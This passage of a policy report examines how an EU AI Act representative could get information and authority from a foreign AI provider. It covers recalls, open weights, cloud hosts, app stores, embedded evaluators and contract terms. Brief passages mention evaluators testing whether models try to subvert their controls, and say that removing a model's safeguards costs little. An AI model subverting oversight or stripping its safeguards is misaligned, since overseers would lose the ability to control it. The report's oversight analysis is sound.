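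Cornelißen reports that on 11 September 2026, when a reporter asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to the same article, the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. An order would have to identify the versions it covered, and R could help P to confirm that list.

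The Commission seems not to have ordered any of these measures by early December. On 24 November, Uuk reported that the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and that campaigners were urging it to go further, up to removing models from the market. On 2 December, Mätzler described requests for information as the AI Office's first formal step. The Commission may have sent an unpublished request under Article 93, but the withdrawal of a popular model would be hard to keep secret.

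### When other people have the weights

If P had released its model's weights, a recall would require disabling copies on other people's computers, which neither P nor R could do.

It is also hard to find out who has the copies. The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They still found much of the use "hard to track", because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees have a reason to emphasise the dangers of Chinese models, because they want American companies to use American ones, but an American open-weight model would be just as hard to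 track.

Releasing a safer version doesn't solve the problem either, because people can keep the dangerous one. The committees also report that removing a model's safeguards can cost only a few thousand dollars in computing. They cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, using a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek had no account to suspend if the attacker ran the model on their own machines.

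P can still do a few useful things:

- remove the official download, so that new users have to look elsewhere;
- ask sites that host copies to take them down;
- warn users about the danger and tell them what to replace the model with;
- contact the companies it knows have built the model into their products.

R can write most of these letters without access to the model, and a European hosting site may take a local law firm more seriously than an unknown sender in Singapore. The letters will mainly influence people who want to obey the law, and a criminal would ignore them. A hospital would probably stop using a model after a credible warning, although the committees say replacing one can take months.

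A similar problem arises with personal data. *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the Berlin data protection authority (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit), warns that removing a person's data from a language model may mean deleting or retraining the whole model. If the developer has published the model, it may also mean deleting all the copies. The authority concludes that people must be able to object before training begins. The same reasoning applies to safety, since P's last chance to control an open-weight model is before it releases the weights.

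If somebody stole a hosted model's weights, P could still shut down its own service, but it would have no more control over the stolen copy than over a downloaded one.

### Cloud hosts and resellers

Article 93 is addressed to providers. If P ignores it, authorities may have to turn to the companies through which P reaches its customers, which they can do without R's help.

A cloud company could stop running P's model on its servers. In June 2026, Fable 5 went offline on the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on Anthropic's own services. The legal basis was a US export control directive, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes as an escalation in how the US uses those controls. But Anthropic was cooperating, so the case doesn't show that an authority can get a cloud company to cut off an unwilling provider.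 Amazon took the social network Parler offline against Parler's wishes in January 2021, but it was enforcing its own terms of service, not an authority's order.

In the EU, authorities can notify a cloud host of illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA). If the host knows of the content and leaves it up, it risks losing its protection from liability. It is unclear whether a dangerous model counts as "illegal content", and a cautious host might wait for a court to decide.

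Resellers are another way to reach customers. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* reports that Vercel, which sells access to many companies' models through one gateway, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and cited the government's directive. In Europe, a company that builds P's model into its own product has duties under the AI Act as the provider of an AI system. If the product is dangerous, a national authority can order that company to fix or withdraw it. The authority can do this even if P never responds, but it has to find each company first.

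### Berlin, Apple, Google and DeepSeek

The best-documented attempt to use app stores against an AI service failed. The Berlin data protection authority found that DeepSeek's app unlawfully sent German users' personal data to China, and on 6 May 2025 asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers, make them lawful or remove the app from German app stores (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025), but DeepSeek didn't comply.

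The authority could have fined DeepSeek, but its head, Meike Kamp, decided against it because she could not have enforced the fine in China (The Edge Singapore, 2025). Instead, on 27 June the authority notified Apple and Google under Article 16 of the DSA that the app was illegal content. It had coordinated this with three other German data protection authorities and informed the Bundesnetzagentur.

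An Article 16 notice requires a platform to review the content but lets it decide the outcome. In August, Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reported that Google did not intend to remove the app and that Apple had not replied. Both had refused by the end of the year, according to the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit. The authority planned to complain through the platforms' own procedures and, if that failed, perhaps go to an out-of-court settlement body, whose decisions would not bind Apple or Google either. There seems to be no public record of what happened next.

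Almost eight months after Berlin first wrote to DeepSeek, the app was still available in app stores in Germany. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should decide complex data protection disputes, and warns that an app could become "illegal" in one country but remain acceptable in another. The objection is fair, because Apple and Google aren't well placed to judge whether Chinese law gives Europeans adequate protection, and they had an understandable reason to wait for a binding decision.

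Even if they had agreed, people could have kept using DeepSeek's website and the app already on their phones. Removing an app from a store makes it harder for new users to find, and that would be a weak response to a model that was helping with cyberattacks.

### Blocking by internet providers

Internet providers can block a whole service. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets an authority demand this when there is a serious risk and nothing else works. The AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems, which would include P's chatbot, but it is less clear that an authority could use it against the model behind the chatbot. The DSA also allows blocking, through a court and under strict conditions. Courts may refuse, as the Paris court did when the French government asked it to block Kick.

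Brazil's suspension of X shows that blocking can work. In August 2024 a Supreme Court justice ordered the site blocked and threatened to fine people who used a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) to reach it, and internet providers cut it off. The justice lifted the block in October, after X had paid its fines and appointed a representative. Blocking an AI service would be harder if European companies reached the model through a large cloud platform, because an internet provider can't easily separate that traffic from everything else the platform carries.

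### Is the threat of losing the EU market enough?

One could argue that R doesn't need control over the model because P has a strong reason to obey. Suppose P has a turnover of €2 billion, of which €400 million comes from the EU. If P refuses a Commission request to restrict the model, it risks a fine of up to €60 million. Losing the EU market would cost it about €1.1 million a day. P's managers would almost certainly tell their engineers to comply, and R would only have to forward the request and check that the model had stopped.

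This is a good argument when the provider hosts its model and has time to respond. X gave in to Brazil even though its owner had publicly fought the order. Anthropic disagreed with the US directive but still shut down two models the same evening, although a company has more to fear from its own government than from a foreign one.

The argument is much weaker in the first hours of an incident, when P may not know what is happening and the Commission may not have written to it. If thieves are using the model through stolen accounts at 3:00 in Singapore, the engineer will still be asleep, however much P wants to keep its European customers. The threat can also discourage candour, because a provider that could lose €400 million a year has a reason to describe an incident as minor. R has only P's account of the incident and may repeat that description to the AI Office.

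The threat of a fine achieves little against a provider with no EU revenue or assets. Kamp saw no point in fining DeepSeek, and Clearview has left fines unpaid. Such a provider may still cooperate to protect its reputation or because it wants to enter the EU market later. DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea but not in Italy or Berlin, so authorities could not rely on its cooperation.

R's lack of control does matter in that case, but a provider that refuses to restrict its model is very unlikely to give a Brussels law firm the means to do so, and may not appoint a representative at all. If the model is hosted, the authorities have to send requests to cloud companies, app stores and internet providers, and should prepare these before an emergency. If the weights are public, the authorities can ask hosting sites to remove copies and help hospitals, banks and other likely targets protect themselves.

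## Arrangements that would give a representative information and authority

Many of R's problems come from its mandate, and P could fix them without a change in the law. Nothing in the AI Act stops P from sending R regular reports, giving it a telephone number that somebody always answers, or letting it file an incident report alone. But some of what the AI Office needs to know would be dangerous to keep in a law firm's email, so P and R should first decide which information should go through R.

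### What the AI Office needs to know, and who should send it

Oversight of a model like P's depends on at least six kinds of information.

| Information | Who at P has it | How often it should move | Sensitivity | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of capability and safeguard tests | Evaluation team, and outside evaluators | Before release, after any major change, and at least every six months | High for biology questions and ways around safeguards, otherwise moderate | Full version to the AI Office, and a copy to R without the dangerous details |
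| Training and internal use of new models | Research managers | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | High, mainly for commercial reasons | Straight to the AI Office, with a dated receipt to R |
| Monitoring data | Monitoring team | Counts every month, raw logs only on request | Very high, because logs contain users' conversations | Counts through R, logs straight to the AI Office |
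| Security of the weights | Security team | Every six months, and at once after a breach | Highest | Straight to the AI Office, while R learns only the date of the last outside audit |
| Near misses | Engineers on call | Within five days if outsiders were at risk, otherwise every month | Moderate to high | To R and the AI Office at the same time |
| Progress of fixes | Safeguards engineers | Every week until the fix works | Moderate | Through R |

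The six months for test results come from the Code of Practice. The 90 days come from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). The other intervals are rough suggestions.

The AI Office probably knows least about the internal use of models. Customers, researchers and journalists can see what a released model does. But in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that regulators have no independent way to find out which models a company runs internally, or what it uses them for. They contrast this with US nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. In the EU, P has to submit a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. Until then, the main document is P's safety framework, which describes its precautions in general terms.

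Charnock and colleagues suggest 15 questions about internal models and would start with four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to them?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

R doesn't need the answers, which could help a rival or an attacker. A dated receipt is enough for R to notice if P stops sending the answers. Charnock and colleagues accept that such reports are hard to verify without access to the models, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false report would leave a written record. That may be optimistic about a company like P, which has €400 million of European sales to lose.

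Near misses are the other large gap. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes them, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no widely adopted system for tracking them in AI, although other high-risk industries track them routinely. Other governments' rules won't necessarily make P collect the information either. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 78 of the 105 entries on serious incident reporting record that no rule exists.

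*Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaviour by AI models, argues that regulators need a count of the near misses developers contained as well as the failures. But a low count can also mean that the developer missed cases. According to the paper, Anthropic's first scan of its records missed one of four incidents, and its offline monitoring does not cover all internal use. R should therefore ask P what share of internal use it monitored. If P found three near misses while monitoring 60% of use, it may well have had five in total.

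P also has to keep these records before it knows it will need them. As *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes, the Code recognises that a company can't rely on reconstructing an incident afterwards.

### Drug safety, medical devices and electronic evidence

The EU already asks more of a local person in three other fields.

| | Qualified person for drug safety | Representative for medical devices | Representative for electronic evidence |
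|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The company's safety system and news of emerging concerns | Technical documentation, and an expert in device regulation | Whatever it needs to obtain the data in an order |
| Authority | Enough to influence the company's safety work | None over the manufacturer, but it must resign if the manufacturer breaks the rules | The powers and resources to comply with orders |
| Liability | Mainly the company's, though some countries can penalise the person | Shared with the manufacturer for defective devices, if the manufacturer broke its obligations | Shared with the service for failing to comply |
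| Main deadlines | 15 days to report a serious suspected side effect | 2 to 15 days for the manufacturer to report a serious incident | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency |

A company that sells medicines in the EU must have a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance" (monitoring side effects). This person has to live and work in the EU, and authorities must be able to reach them at any hour. They may be an employee or a contractor. They must be trained in pharmacovigilance and, if they aren't a doctor, have one to help them. The company must also give them enough authority to influence how it monitors its medicines.

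This is the best template for R's job, because the law gives information and authority to whoever holds the post. The 15-day deadline for reporting a serious side effect generally runs from when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has the basic facts. An equivalent rule for AI would count R's knowledge as P's, settling a question that the Code leaves open.

Even so, the qualified person may not hear about everything. In 2012, British inspectors found that Roche, the Swiss drug company, had left about 80,000 reports from a US patient programme unassessed, including more than 15,000 reports of deaths. Roche had a qualified person throughout, but it took an inspection to uncover the problem. The European Medicines Agency concluded the following year that the reports did not change its view of Roche's medicines.

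The representative of a foreign medical device manufacturer has tasks very like R's, plus some useful extra requirements. It must always have a regulatory expert available who has either a relevant degree and a year's experience or four years' experience. If an authority asks for access to a device, the representative must forward the request and then check that the authority gets access. When a manufacturer changes representative, an agreement must cover the transfer of documents. P and R could adopt all of these requirements by contract, but a regulatory expert still could not judge a biology test.

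Shared liability is harder to copy for AI. It lets a patient in Lyon with a faulty implant claim against a firm in Europe instead of suing on another continent. The rule has applied since May 2021, but no well-known judgment seems to have tested it. An insurer can use decades of records to estimate how often hip implants fail, but it has almost no data for estimating how often an AI model will disable a port.

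Since 18 August 2026, judicial authorities in one EU country have been able to order an online service's representative in another to hand over data for a criminal case. The deadline is eight hours when there is an imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, or to critical infrastructure. Both the service and its representative can face penalties of up to 2% of the service's worldwide turnover, and neither can use poor communication between them as an excuse.

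Less than four months is too short a time to judge the results. Such tight deadlines are reasonable because the task is narrow. An order specifies the data, and a service can build a system that retrieves it at any hour. Finding out whether a model caused an incident can take much longer, as OpenAI's nine days in July showed. The rule about excuses would still work well for AI, because P would soon find a faster contact if it knew that a slow e-mail contact was no defence.

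### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators have much more access to a model than any of these representatives have to a product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators with access to a company's systems can also find weaknesses outside the model. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

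In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. Anthropic reasons that some safety information would help attackers or competitors if published, so METR studies the information and publishes conclusions.

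The first results came on 5 November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators read a private version of the report and other unpublished data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. R could not have reached that view from the public version alone.

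METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared the same day. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms were better than those in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing.

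R should ask P for a similar right. If P removes a passage from R's copy of a report, it should tell R what kind of information it removed and whether the conclusions depend on it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four organisations with narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, as its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether OpenAI would detect it.
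- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). It is also due to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

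NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

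Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This is a sensible compromise because it reduces the risk of publishing an employee's mistake without letting OpenAI hide its refusal.

Embedded evaluators can't replace a regulator, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let them in and they have no duty under the AI Act to tell the AI Office what they find. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, so it may be premature to speak of "verifying" or "auditing". P could make an embedded team more useful to the AI Office by authorising it in advance to answer officials' questions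 directly.

### Whistleblowers, complaints and direct calls

The AI Office also has ways to get information without the provider's permission. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) describes three tools:

- anyone can complain about a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's exclusive powers;
- companies that build on a model can complain about its provider's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity;
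- people who work with an AI provider can report breaches through a secure and confidential whistleblower tool.

Yicai also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. EU officials say OpenAI informed the Commission before going public. Either way, the information came from OpenAI, which chose when to give it. A whistleblower could have told the AI Office about the warning signs in May or June.

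*The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. The directive would be of limited help to an engineer in Singapore, who would probably have to challenge a dismissal in a Singapore court. She may also never have heard of the reporting tool, so the mandate should require P to tell its staff about it. There seem to be no public figures yet on how many reports any of the tools have received.

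Complaints from outsiders can reveal incidents that the provider's monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But outsiders see only the effects of an incident, so the hospital in Ghent could report that its records had disappeared but couldn't tell the AI Office why.

Complaints can also be delayed. Under the rules for high-risk systems, a company using such a system must report a serious incident to the provider before the authorities. *The Law of Stop* proposes informing both at the same time. If P published R's address and invited customers to copy in the AI Office, a hospital could notify P, R and the AI Office in one e-mail.

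The AI Office could also call P's engineers directly. P would name one engineer each for evaluations, monitoring and security, and update the list when one leaves. However, an engineer might guess at an answer, and P might later dispute what she said. Apollo's arrangement suggests a solution in which the engineer speaks freely, R sends P a written note of the call, and P confirms or corrects it within three working days. This would not help much if P had told its engineers to say as little as possible.

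### Terms R should ask P to sign

R should ask for the following before it accepts the mandate:

- **Duty officers.** P names at least two people who can approve an incident report, and one of them is always available by phone. P tells R before either of them changes.
- **Response times.** P responds within an hour to a suspected serious incident. It takes no more than one working day to name the person who will answer a regulator's question, and three to supply a document.
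- **Reports.** P sends R a copy of every report it sends to the AI Office or receives from an outside evaluator, on the same day. It removes only the details that are too sensitive for R, and explains each removal in the way described above.
- **Engineers.** R can question the people responsible for evaluations, monitoring and incidents for two hours every quarter, and within two working days if an answer looks wrong. P's lawyers can listen but can't answer for them.
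- **Drills.** Twice a year, P and R practise producing an incident report, once without warning at a weekend.
- **Initial reports.** If P hasn't sent a required initial report by 24 hours before the deadline, R can send one with the facts it has, marked as unconfirmed.
- **Insurance.** P pays for €2 million of professional liability cover for R, and compensates R for losses caused by false or missing information from P.
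- **Records and handover.** Both keep incident records for at least five years, the period that *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) gives for the Code. P allows R to tell its successor why it left.

P will probably resist the clause on initial reports, because it lets an outside firm report P to a regulator. But P can always prevent this by reporting on time. The clause would have helped when thieves stole P's weights on a Friday and R had only one e-mail contact. With authority to file, R could have sent a short report on Tuesday afternoon, a few hours after learning of the theft, instead of on Thursday, after the deadline.

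The clause helps only if R hears about the incident, which depends on the duty officer calling. The unannounced drill is the best way to find out whether the officer will call. If nobody at P answers the phone during a Saturday drill, R learns about the problem without waiting for a real incident.

R could have the right to ask the duty officer, who can see the logs, to consider suspending the model and to give a decision with written reasons within two hours. R should not ask for the power to suspend the model, because a lawyer who receives an alarming email can't tell whether the model is responsible, and a mistaken shutdown could harm a hospital that relies on it.

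The mandate should also state that repeatedly missing these deadlines counts as a failure to enable R under Article 54. The AI Office wouldn't have to agree, but R could give it dated evidence of the missed deadlines.

### What this would cost

Suppose R charges €300 an hour for its lawyers' time and pays the same for a technical adviser.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer on call | €300 a week | €15,600 |
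| Reading reports and questioning engineers | 20 hours a quarter | €24,000 |
| Technical adviser | Ten eight-hour days | €24,000 |
| Drills | Two a year, with two lawyers for five hours each | €6,000 |
| Insurance | €2 million of cover | €10,000 |
| Total | | €79,600 |

The insurance premium is the least certain figure, since insurers have little experience of this work. The total is 39 times the price of Prighter's medium plan, but 0.004% of P's €2 billion turnover. P would also have to pay its duty officers, which would add €26,000 a year at €500 a week, though P arguably needs duty officers anyway to meet the Code's two-day deadline.

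This budget would give P and the AI Office faster reports and a more careful reader, but not an independent check of P's tests, because it covers one adviser for ten days. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for a team to carry out most evaluations.

### Would more access make the weights less safe?

Every additional person with sensitive information is another target for thieves. Even specialists have trouble with security. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole an API key for public models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

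A four-lawyer firm would probably be easier to break into than METR, which is a good reason to keep weights, raw logs and security plans away from R, as the routes proposed above do. R could read the more sensitive reports on a system that P controls and that doesn't allow downloads. The AI Act requires R to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so R needs decent security even if P gives it nothing more.

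### Would liability drive away good firms?

Heavy liability would probably lead careful firms to decline the work, leaving it to firms with few assets to lose. Suppose R were jointly liable for P's fines, and P had a 1 in 200 chance each year of a €60 million fine. The expected cost would be €300,000 a year, almost four times the whole budget above. In many countries R couldn't insure against a regulatory fine, and with a turnover of €1 million it couldn't pay one of that size.

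R currently faces no fine under Article 101, even if it loses the file or leaves a letter unopened for a month. A fine of up to €50,000 for failures in R's own tasks would be large enough to matter to a small firm without ruining it, and would give R more reason to insist on the terms above.

### Can small providers afford it?

On these terms, a provider with a turnover of €5 million would have to spend 1.6% of it on a representative, which is a lot. However, few companies that small are likely to train a model with systemic risk. If one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations takes almost 7 million chip-hours. At €2 an hour, computing alone would cost about €14 million. The cost will fall as chips improve, so smaller companies may cross the threshold later.

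A small provider with a less capable model has no duty to report serious incidents under Article 55, so a named contact, agreed response times and a current copy of the provider's documents could be enough for its representative. This arrangement might add a few thousand euros a year to the basic fee.

### Would a subsidiary be any better informed?

Legislators could require a provider that has a local subsidiary to appoint it as representative, as South Korea's privacy law does. The subsidiary might get a quicker reply from headquarters than R would, but a sales office in Dublin with no duty officer to call could miss a weekend deadline just as easily.

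The drug-safety rules suggest a better approach, which is to require that the post come with particular information and authority, whoever holds it. Article 54 could specify what "enable" includes, such as evaluation reports, a duty officer and time with engineers. In the meantime, the Commission could publish a template mandate with terms like these. Providers could ignore it, but a representative could present its terms as standard and would be less likely to lose the client to a cheaper firm by asking for them.
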